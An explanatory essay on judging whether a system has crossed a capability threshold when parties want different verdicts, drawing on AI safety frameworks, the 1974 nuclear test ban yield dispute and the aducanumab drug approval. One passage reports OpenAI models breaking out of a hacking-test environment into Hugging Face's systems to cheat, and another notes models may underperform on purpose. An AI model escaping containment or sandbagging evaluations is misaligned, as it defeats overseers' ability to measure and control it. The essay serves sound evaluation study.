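# Judging whether a system has crossed a capability threshold when the parties want different verdicts

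## How a capability threshold is judged, and who gains from each verdict

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule, a duty or a payment takes effect. For example, a drug may go on sale once it works well enough. A nuclear test breaks a treaty if the explosion is too large. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) may have to add safeguards once its model can hack well-defended computers. In each case, somebody must declare whether the system has crossed the threshold, and this verdict can be wrong. The people who run, pay for or report the measurement often gain more from one verdict than from the other.

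In AI, most such thresholds come from safety frameworks, documents in which developers set danger levels for their own models and say what they will do when a model reaches one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require them.

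### From an ability to a verdict

Reaching a verdict usually takes five steps: define the ability, choose a test, run it, compare the score with a cut-off, and report the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers all five. It places a model at the "High" level for biology and chemistry if the model gives meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021.

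Nobody can test that directly without helping novices build a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several designs. In one, the model attempts tasks an attacker would need to carry out. In another, a human uplift trial, people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, including work such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

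A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score near zero whatever its ability, and a model without the right software may fail hacking tasks that it could otherwise do. Testers therefore use prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries to make a model show its full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI says it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available at the time.

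OpenAI writes its own capability thresholds, picks the tests, runs most of them and judges the results. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above or below one does not settle whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment" and may ask for deeper study. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The public learns of the outcome mainly through a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

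### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false "not crossed" verdict lets a developer release a dangerous system without the safeguards its abilities call for, and most of the harm falls on strangers. OpenAI's thresholds concern thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few of the victims would be its customers or shareholders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, treats this as an ordinary market failure, because companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

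A false verdict of "crossed" delays the developer and reduces its sales, and it deprives users of a product they could safely have had. Astra, a model that OpenAI placed at its highest hacking level in September 2026, gives an idea of how large these losses can be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits affect agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems against AI-assisted attacks. If such a verdict is mistaken, these losses bring no gain in safety.

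*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a rule for weighing an unsafe release against a needless delay. A regulator should allow release only if, after testing, the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. If L is 100 and the regulator starts from even odds, clean results have to bring the odds down to one in a hundred. That requires at least 915 trials if the harmful behaviour would occur once in a hundred trials, 9,204 if once in a thousand, and 92,097 if once in ten thousand. With existing practice, evaluators can comfortably run 915 trials but not 92,097.

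Statistics cannot determine L, though. A developer and a member of the public may accept every number in a test report and still want different verdicts, because they stand to lose different things.

### Which verdict each party wants

Drug approval is the textbook case of parties wanting different verdicts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a company that wants its treatment authorized as widely and quickly as possible, and a regulator that wants effective treatments on the market and ineffective ones off it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the regulator) controls access to something the agent (the company) wants, and the agent may know more than the principal.

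The cut-off changes what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of products that are less likely to work. Suppose a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial that costs $10 million. The company still expects to profit from the trial if approval would bring in more than $200 million. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) therefore models a regulator who anticipates which companies will seek approval when setting the cut-off, and checks the model against public data on drug approvals.

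An AI developer may want either verdict, whereas a drug company always wants "crossed". The developer's reasons for wanting to stay below the threshold are the duties and delays just described. Competition strengthens those reasons, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Anterola and colleagues worry that competition could also weaken the rules, since if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, others have a reason to match it.

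A danger rating is also a statement about how good the product is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, opened by calling Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The next sentence announced that it was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This suggests how easily a company can combine a warning about danger with a claim about quality. It is not evidence that OpenAI wanted the verdict for marketing reasons, and the verdict did slow the company down. Public test results already help sell models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models them as a shared target that developers use to judge which abilities will be profitable, although its data do not establish that the tests cause companies to converge on the same abilities. Some contracts also tie money directly to a threshold.

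A company's preferred verdict depends largely on what the verdict triggers. If a model reaches the Critical level under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which gives it a strong reason to stay below that level. Once a company has built the required safeguards, crossing a threshold is much less of a burden and may impress investors.

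Regulators have mixed interests too. An official who would be blamed for a visible disaster has a reason to lean towards "crossed", because few people hear about a useful product that arrived late. Yet governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and may hesitate to slow their own developers if other countries do not take comparable measures. A government judging a foreign rival may well prefer the opposite verdict from the one it would want for a domestic company.

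### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that fails a task might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or another try, so failure is weaker evidence about its capability than success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but still strong example. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When the Naptime project gave the same model new supporting tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Reading the 5% as a ceiling would have badly underestimated the model, and OpenAI's own framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

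Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the argument into a simple model. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their illustrations, and write y for an AI system's true level. Tests target different points on the scale. Those aimed above y always come back negative, while those aimed below it may detect the ability or miss it. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects the ability. It can be lower than y but not higher, so its bias, the average of ŷ minus y, is never positive.

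How far short it falls depends on the tests' sensitivity, r, the rate of detection per unit of the scale. The estimate ends up at or below some level x only if every test between x and the truth misses, which happens with probability

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If r is a constant k, the chance of noticing that a system at danger level y has passed a threshold T is 1 − exp(−k(y − T)). This chance is close to zero just past the threshold. If T is 5 and k is 0.5, a system at 5.5 goes unnoticed 78% of the time, and one at 10 goes unnoticed 8% of the time. The average shortfall settles at about 1/k, which here is two units of danger.

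Evaluators miss more crossings when their tests have gaps. Bova and colleagues consider evaluators who have few tests for dangers above level 6, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above that level. For a system at level 10, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% with the weaker set of tests. It is about 10% with a set four times as sensitive below level 6. If the threshold is well above level 6, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

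These numbers are illustrations. Real dangers do not line up on one scale, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from actual evaluations. They also assume there are no false alarms, which is a large simplification. Models can answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, and may have seen the questions in training, so a score is a lower bound on ability only if the model did the tasks as intended. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the problems in training, and built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a different kind of case. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment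 and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This made their scores worthless as a measure of the assigned tasks, though the break-in was itself fairly good evidence of hacking ability.

### Moving the verdict without lying

Tests establish only a lower bound on a system's capability, so a party that wants "not crossed" can help its case by looking less hard for the capability. It has other options, most of which also serve a party that wants "crossed", and none of them requires a false statement.

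- Choice of test. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models scored around 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against about 22% for human experts. In Anthropic's trials of nearly the whole path to a biological weapon, the help from one model multiplied participants' raw protocol scores by 1.97, just under the company's cut-off of 2. A party can reach for whichever kind of test suits it.

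- Elicitation effort. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists what a good-faith test includes: enough scenarios, enough participants, a version of the model that needs no tricks to get past its refusals, and permission to add tools and further training. A tester can economize on any of these and describe the result accurately. A model may also underperform of its own accord.

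- When to stop. A developer can accept the first convenient score, or keep testing until one arrives. Deadlines have a similar effect, and Bova and colleagues note that leading developers typically gave outside evaluators little time. Because nobody can test constantly, developers also leave a safety buffer, a margin measured in computing power or months, and can argue about its size.

- Which result to report. OpenAI's framework allows the company to summarize or redact its public disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. A developer can also report danger only after adding safeguards, which makes an able model look like a weak one. Choosing the best of many entries is the same move in the other direction.

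- Wording of the threshold. OpenAI's cyber levels depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm to be expected. By Anterola and colleagues' reading, one model can meet OpenAI's "High" definition without triggering Google DeepMind's. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators justify why a given level of ability makes the threat more likely, and that experts reach consensus on whether a model exceeds it. Vague wording makes both harder.

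- Burden of proof, the rule for what follows when the evidence is unclear. It can be "crossed unless ruled out" or "not crossed unless shown". In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It tightened its controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. The positive finding came on September 1, so the opposite rule would have left those 25 days without a trigger.

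The burden of proof probably matters most, because tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do and can never strictly rule an ability out. Under "crossed unless ruled out", somebody has to decide how much failed effort to elicit the ability is enough. Under "not crossed unless shown", a developer that tests less makes its model look safer.

Staff acting in good faith can also reach a biased verdict. One barrier Bova and colleagues list is motivated reasoning, where staff working to a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then put their remaining effort into tests that justify the dismissal.

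### Twenty tasks and a pass mark of ten

Suppose a rule applies to any model that can solve at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. The test consists of 20 tasks drawn at random from that class, and a score of 10 or more means "crossed". A model that can solve 55% of the class has crossed the threshold and will score 11 on average. But even an honest test will give it a false "not crossed" about 25% of the time, because the random draw will include too few tasks it can solve.

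If the developer runs three such tests, each with fresh tasks, and publishes only one, it needs just one low score. The chance that all three scores are 10 or more is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the developer can show a real "below" result about 58% of the time. A developer that wants to be above the line has even better odds. If its model truly solves 45% of the tasks, one test gives a false "crossed" about 41% of the time, and at least one of three tests does so about 79% of the time.

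| Rule for the verdict | Model at 55% judged "not crossed" | Model at 45% judged "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 10 or more counts as crossed | 25% | 41% |
| One test, 11 or more counts as crossed | 41% | 25% |
| Three tests, lowest score counts | 58% | 7% |
| Three tests, highest score counts | 2% | 79% |
| Three tests pooled, 30 or more out of 60 | 18% | 26% |

Changing "at least half" to "more than half" raises the first error from 25% to 41%. Counting only the highest score is a small-scale version of Bova and colleagues' estimator. This rule almost never misses a real crossing, but here a weaker model can score above the threshold by luck, so the rule wrongly judges that most models slightly below the threshold have crossed it. Pooling all the runs removes the developer's choice and reduces both errors compared with a single test, provided the parties fix the number of runs before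 anyone sees a score. Even then, a model five points above the threshold has nearly a one-in-five chance of being judged below it.

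## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Pooling many runs reduces random error, but it cannot correct a method that consistently gives results that are too high. In the 1980s, an error of this kind helped convince the United States government that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a nuclear treaty. In 1988 the two countries each measured a test on the other's territory, partly to settle whether it was.

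President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on July 3, 1974. It banned underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

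The limit was a political choice. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the delegations were told to draft the text and leave the yield blank for the two leaders to fill in. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, so the Americans most likely chose 150 because it would barely disturb their weapons program.

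The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since a bomb can explode with more force than its designers predict.

### From ground motion to kilotons

A 150-kiloton explosion is easy to detect from abroad and to distinguish from an earthquake. Estimating its size is harder, and *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* (1988) calls this step "remarkably contentious".

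An underground explosion sends compression waves, known as P waves, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, correct it for distance and take its logarithm. The result is a magnitude, on which one whole unit means a wave ten times as large. They average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the average to a yield with the formula

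magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

The constants a and b have to come from explosions of known yield. The United States relied mainly on its own tests in Nevada, along with some French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that, without a correction, American analysts were therefore estimating the yields of Soviet tests as if the tests had taken place in Nevada.

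The Nevada test site lies in a geologically young region where the rock below the crust is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and this rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, and seismologists call the difference the bias. The Americans had early warning of the problem in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

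The government kept its values of a and b secret, so suppose for illustration that b is 0.75 and the bias is 0.35 magnitude units. The bias then adds 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47, to the logarithm of the estimated yield. This multiplies the estimate by 10^0.47, or about 2.9, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440.

Analysts can remove the error by subtracting the bias from the magnitude before they convert it. The difficulty is deciding how much to subtract. If the true bias is 0.35, the choice has these effects:

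| Correction subtracted | Reading for a true 150-kiloton test | True yield of a test that reads 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 kilotons | 51 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 238 kilotons | 95 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 110 kilotons | 204 kilotons |

With a correction of 0.20, a country testing at the legal limit would appear to exceed it by more than half. With a correction of 0.45, it could test at 200 kilotons and appear to comply. Experts argued for values across this range, so whoever chose the correction largely decided whether a country was found to comply.

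### Who wanted which verdict

The Soviet government wanted a verdict of "not crossed". In Washington, the verdict people wanted depended on their view of a different treaty, a complete ban on nuclear tests.

President Jimmy Carter, who wanted a complete test ban, withdrew the 150-kiloton treaty from the Senate, partly because supporters of a full ban feared that opponents would use a ratification vote to attach crippling conditions. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed further limits and insisted on settling the verification of the existing treaty first. A finding that the Soviets had probably cheated supported that position, as did a finding that nobody could measure their tests well enough to know. Van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed more of them. Governments that test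 AI models and have a stake in the result face a similar conflict.

Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study that the Reagan administration attacked. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged for seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But some of the evidence for their account comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had the opposite interest because it designs nuclear weapons and a test ban would have restricted its work. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) cites letters in which a Livermore official said the laboratory's internal studies had found no evidence that the Soviets had cheated.

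### The fight over the correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the unit's estimates needed a bias correction. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

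Evernden and Marsh, a government geophysicist and a defense analyst writing in a personal capacity, describe the episode more harshly. They say officials imposed a correction of 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already supported at least 0.40.

Even on the more charitable account, the panel had built a safety margin into the formula for measuring yield. A cautious government can reasonably decide to investigate any test that might have exceeded the limit. But with the margin in the formula, the results looked like best estimates and became evidence of violations, though the margin was meant to avoid missing them.

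Seismologists could estimate the bias without Soviet help. One method compared P waves with surface waves, which travel near the top of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For explosions with the same surface-wave magnitude, Soviet P-wave magnitudes were about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher. Hot rock also slows P waves, and Evernden used arrival times in Soviet earthquake bulletins to derive a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A method based on the mix of frequencies in the waves gave 0.35.

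CIA estimates of Soviet warhead yields provided a check from outside seismology. Between 1973 and 1976 the Soviets deployed missiles with warheads that the CIA estimated at 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large Soviet tests from before the limit were 600 to 800 kilotons, and Evernden and Marsh knew of no Soviet warhead of that size. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates for the same tests were 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument is weaker than the seismic evidence because it assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield, but it also supports the larger correction.

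Those who suspected cheating pointed to the largest magnitudes at the Kazakhstan site, which rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. Under the Nevada formula, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to 600 to 700 kilotons. Some analysts reasoned that, even with a correction, the Soviets must have tested up to the limit at first and beyond it afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that yields at the site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviets might also have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. The rise was good evidence that yields had increased, but it could not establish whether they exceeded 150 kilotons.

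Government panels kept recommending larger corrections, and officials raised the figure several times, but the accusations continued. In March 1987 Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

### The 1988 study and the shifting standard

Three congressional committees had asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, to examine the question. Its advisory panel included university seismologists, staff from the weapons laboratories and a former director of the CIA.

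The May 1988 study found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. This would be expected if both countries complied but tested up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will have estimates slightly above that. For the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, the study reprinted outside calculations that used a bias of 0.35. These estimates averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 with surface waves included where available. The study concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

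It also criticized how the Defense Department had explained the uncertainty to the Senate. The department said its estimates were good to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. For three such tests in a row, it was about 1 in 64,000. A cheater also could not rely on random error, which is as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it. Only too large a correction would have given the Soviets a dependable way to cheat, and the critics of the official figure had to take that risk seriously.

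The study compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. Police who know their radar is imperfect do not write a ticket for 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation had probably occurred.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to demand more accurate measurements. In 1974 it had accepted a factor of two. The Reagan administration then promoted CORRTEX, which uses a cable lowered into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration put the accuracy of CORRTEX at a factor of 1.3, and 1.3 became the new standard. According to the study, many people believed that officials chose 1.3 because CORRTEX could meet it. The study also estimated that seismic methods would be as accurate once the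 Soviet site had been calibrated with explosions of known yield.

CORRTEX works only when the host country announces a test and lets foreign technicians prepare for it, so it cannot detect a secret explosion. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior nuclear policy post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials considered this an advantage, because the longer negotiators spent on a method that was irrelevant to a complete test ban, the easier it would be to resist one. The White House also rejected a 1987 proposal from members of Congress to install 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while faulting seismologists for having no data from there.

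Administration witnesses told a House committee that the 1988 study was "flawed". Van der Vink and Paine report that the committee asked for technical evidence and never received any.

### Each side measures the other's test

Calibrating a test site requires explosions whose yields both sides accept. Under the treaty's original terms, each country would have disclosed the yields of two past tests in every geologically distinct area. But neither could have checked the other's figures, and a country that understated its yields would have made all its later tests look smaller.

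In 1987, weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats with this problem. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the two sides decided to settle the matter with experiments that would let specialists compare the accuracy of their methods. In July, the Soviets had proposed that each country measure explosions at the other's site, using both CORRTEX and seismic waves. This led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which scientists from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada on August 17 and another at Semipalatinsk on September 14.

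This kind of joint calibration does not require the parties to trust each other, because each measures the yield with its own instruments. The parties can also compare methods on an undisputed test and apply what they learn to disputed ones, including old ones. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that the Soviets would have been unlikely to offer such a calibration if they had been testing above the limit, since it would help expose past violations. The offer is suggestive evidence of compliance, although it came 11 years after the limit took effect.

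The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the limit. Soviet seismic measurements gave a yield of 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned figure. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty. It may well have been right, since CORRTEX is accurate only to within a factor of 1.3 and both readings fall within that error. But American officials were now allowing for measurement error in their own test, as critics had asked them to do for Soviet tests.

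*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined P waves and surface waves to estimate the yield of the Semipalatinsk test at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves from earlier work, so they could not have adjusted the bias to fit the answer. The result supported the larger corrections and the case that past Soviet tests had complied, although one explosion is a small sample. The estimate also had an uncertainty factor of 1.62, giving a range of roughly 70 to 183 kilotons, so the seismic reading alone could not have ruled out a yield above the limit.

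Each camp found support for its view in the experiments. In a statement of September 14, 1988, the White House said that they had shown the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method", and should allow the Soviets to accept its routine use. Seismologists could point to the agreement at Semipalatinsk. According to the Arms Control Association, the new verification rules of June 1990 provided for both hydrodynamic measurement, the category that includes CORRTEX, and seismic monitoring, along with on-site inspection. The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in September, and it entered into force on December 11, 1990.

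The experiment probably helped by showing that each country would let the other's scientists work at its test site. This effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War, which was making many agreements easier. The new rules were never tried on a Soviet weapon, because the last Soviet test took place on October 24, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### What remained contested

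The United States never formally withdrew the accusation. Bush's first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. A reader could take this as a milder charge or as a hint that the evidence had been wrong.

The critics had not fully agreed among themselves either. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large Soviet tests. They suspected that details of the rock or small errors in the formula explained the excess, but allowed that each test might have been somewhat above 150. They also argued that testing at 175 would have given the Soviets no technical advantage. On this evidence, small breaches remain possible, but repeated tests at two or three times the limit are very unlikely.

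A single calibration could not settle the remaining doubt, because the bias varied within the Soviet site. Ringdal (1989) found a difference of about 0.13 magnitude units between explosions in two parts of the same testing area. With b at 0.75, that difference changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5, so a calibration from one part could make a 150-kiloton test in the other look like 220 or 100 kilotons.

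The Soviets had given the American government the yields of five past tests in addition to the one from the joint experiment. More data would have helped, but the government refused to publish these yields. A Soviet official said his government had no objection to releasing the joint experiment's data, while the former American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had never agreed to release it. Campaigners sued for the figures, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. Outside researchers had to rely on yields that a Soviet journal published in 1989. A seismic station in Norway had usable recordings of only four of the more recent explosions on that list, and the seismic estimates for all four fell within the factor of 1.3 that the administration had claimed for CORRTEX.

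## Aducanumab and the choice of endpoints in drug trials

The American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to measure the yield of a nuclear test, but they agreed that yield was what mattered. In a drug trial, the choice of what to measure can decide the verdict. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, on the basis of brain scans, although its outside advisers had rejected the evidence that the drug helped patients.

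### What a trial measures

An endpoint is an outcome that researchers use to judge a clinical trial. A trial succeeds or fails on its primary endpoint. Secondary endpoints add detail, but good results on them do not normally make up for failure on the primary endpoint.

Naming one primary endpoint in advance makes a useless drug less likely to pass a trial by chance. Suppose such a drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single endpoint. With 12 independent endpoints, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real endpoints overlap, which lowers this figure, but a company that can pick its endpoint after seeing the results still faces a much easier test.

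Some endpoints measure what patients care about, such as survival or memory. Others are surrogates, such as blood tests or scans, which researchers expect to predict those outcomes. Surrogates save time, because blood pressure can change within weeks while strokes may take years to appear. But a treatment can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, or even while doing harm. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists two trials of hormone treatment after menopause. The first, published in 1995, used blood fats and blood pressure as endpoints and found a benefit. The second, published in 2002, counted new cases of heart disease and found harm.

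The FDA normally wants evidence that a drug benefits patients. For serious illnesses it can also grant accelerated approval, based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can remove the drug from the market if that trial fails.

### One success and one failure

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid beta forms clumps called plaques in the brain. Many researchers think this build-up drives the disease. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears the plaques, and in 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, EMERGE enrolled 1,643 patients with early Alzheimer's and ENGAGE enrolled 1,653. Each patient received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks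 for about 18 months.

The primary endpoint was the change in a clinical score. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that a clinician scores the patient by interviewing them and someone who knows them well, then rating six areas, including memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18. Secondary endpoints covered other tests of thinking and daily living.

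Biogen had planned an interim futility analysis to check whether the trials still had a realistic chance of success. The data cut-off was in December 2018, according to a timeline from the University of Washington (2022). The analysis pooled the two trials and predicted failure, so Biogen stopped both in March 2019. Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. With the data that arrived after the cut-off included, EMERGE had met its primary endpoint at the high dose.

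ENGAGE had not. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives these results for the high dose, where a negative number means that patients on the drug declined less than those on placebo:

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from placebo, in points | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Amyloid plaque | Reduced | Reduced |

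In EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35, which is 22% less. The low dose made no significant difference in either trial.

A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from a benefit of about 0.39 to a harm of about 0.03, which is consistent with a small benefit or none. The trials differ by 0.42 points, and two identical trials of the same drug would differ by at least that much about one time in 20 by chance. The conflict could therefore be due to chance or to a real difference in how the trials went.

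### The search for an explanation

The most plausible real difference between the trials was the dose. Carriers of the APOE4 gene variant are more prone to brain swelling and bleeding on the drug, so at first they received less of it, even in the high-dose group. Biogen raised their dose partway through. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that, because the trials enrolled patients at different times, 29% of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 high doses did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE. FDA reviewers also found that the high-dose group in ENGAGE happened to contain more patients whose disease was progressing unusually fast.

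These explanations are reasonable, but Biogen and the FDA looked for them after seeing which trial had failed. Patients who stay for 14 infusions may also differ from those who drop out, so a comparison restricted to them loses much of the protection of random assignment.

The FDA's own reviewers disagreed, according to its decision memorandum (FDA, 2021). The clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive because its secondary endpoints showed an effect in the same direction as the primary one. The clinical pharmacology team ran simulations and judged it practically impossible for a drug no better than placebo to produce the overall pattern of results. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, replied that only the analyses planned in advance were valid, and those gave one positive trial and one negative. He added that an unusually fast decline among later placebo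 patients might account for the apparent benefit in EMERGE. RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that he told a public meeting there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect" and called for another study.

Two other problems affected even the positive trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* notes that the early stop left almost half the participants without final measurements, so Biogen and the FDA had to estimate the missing results. Patients who had brain swelling could also work out that they were on the drug, which can affect how they and their families answer questions. The APOE4 carriers who seemed to benefit most were also the most likely to have found out. Biogen answered that excluding data collected after such side effects did not change the overall result, but Massie objected that the exclusion left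 the groups unbalanced.

### A year of joint work

Biogen had an interest in approval because it estimated that aducanumab could bring in as much as $18 billion a year. FDA officials saw a chance to approve the first drug that changed the course of Alzheimer's. Billy Dunn, who directed the agency's neuroscience office, thought EMERGE might be "a home run".

In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the trial data together. Staff of two congressional committees spent 18 months investigating what followed and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). (Aduhelm is the drug's trade name.) They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting July 2019. At least 66 of these have no official record, so the full number is unknown.

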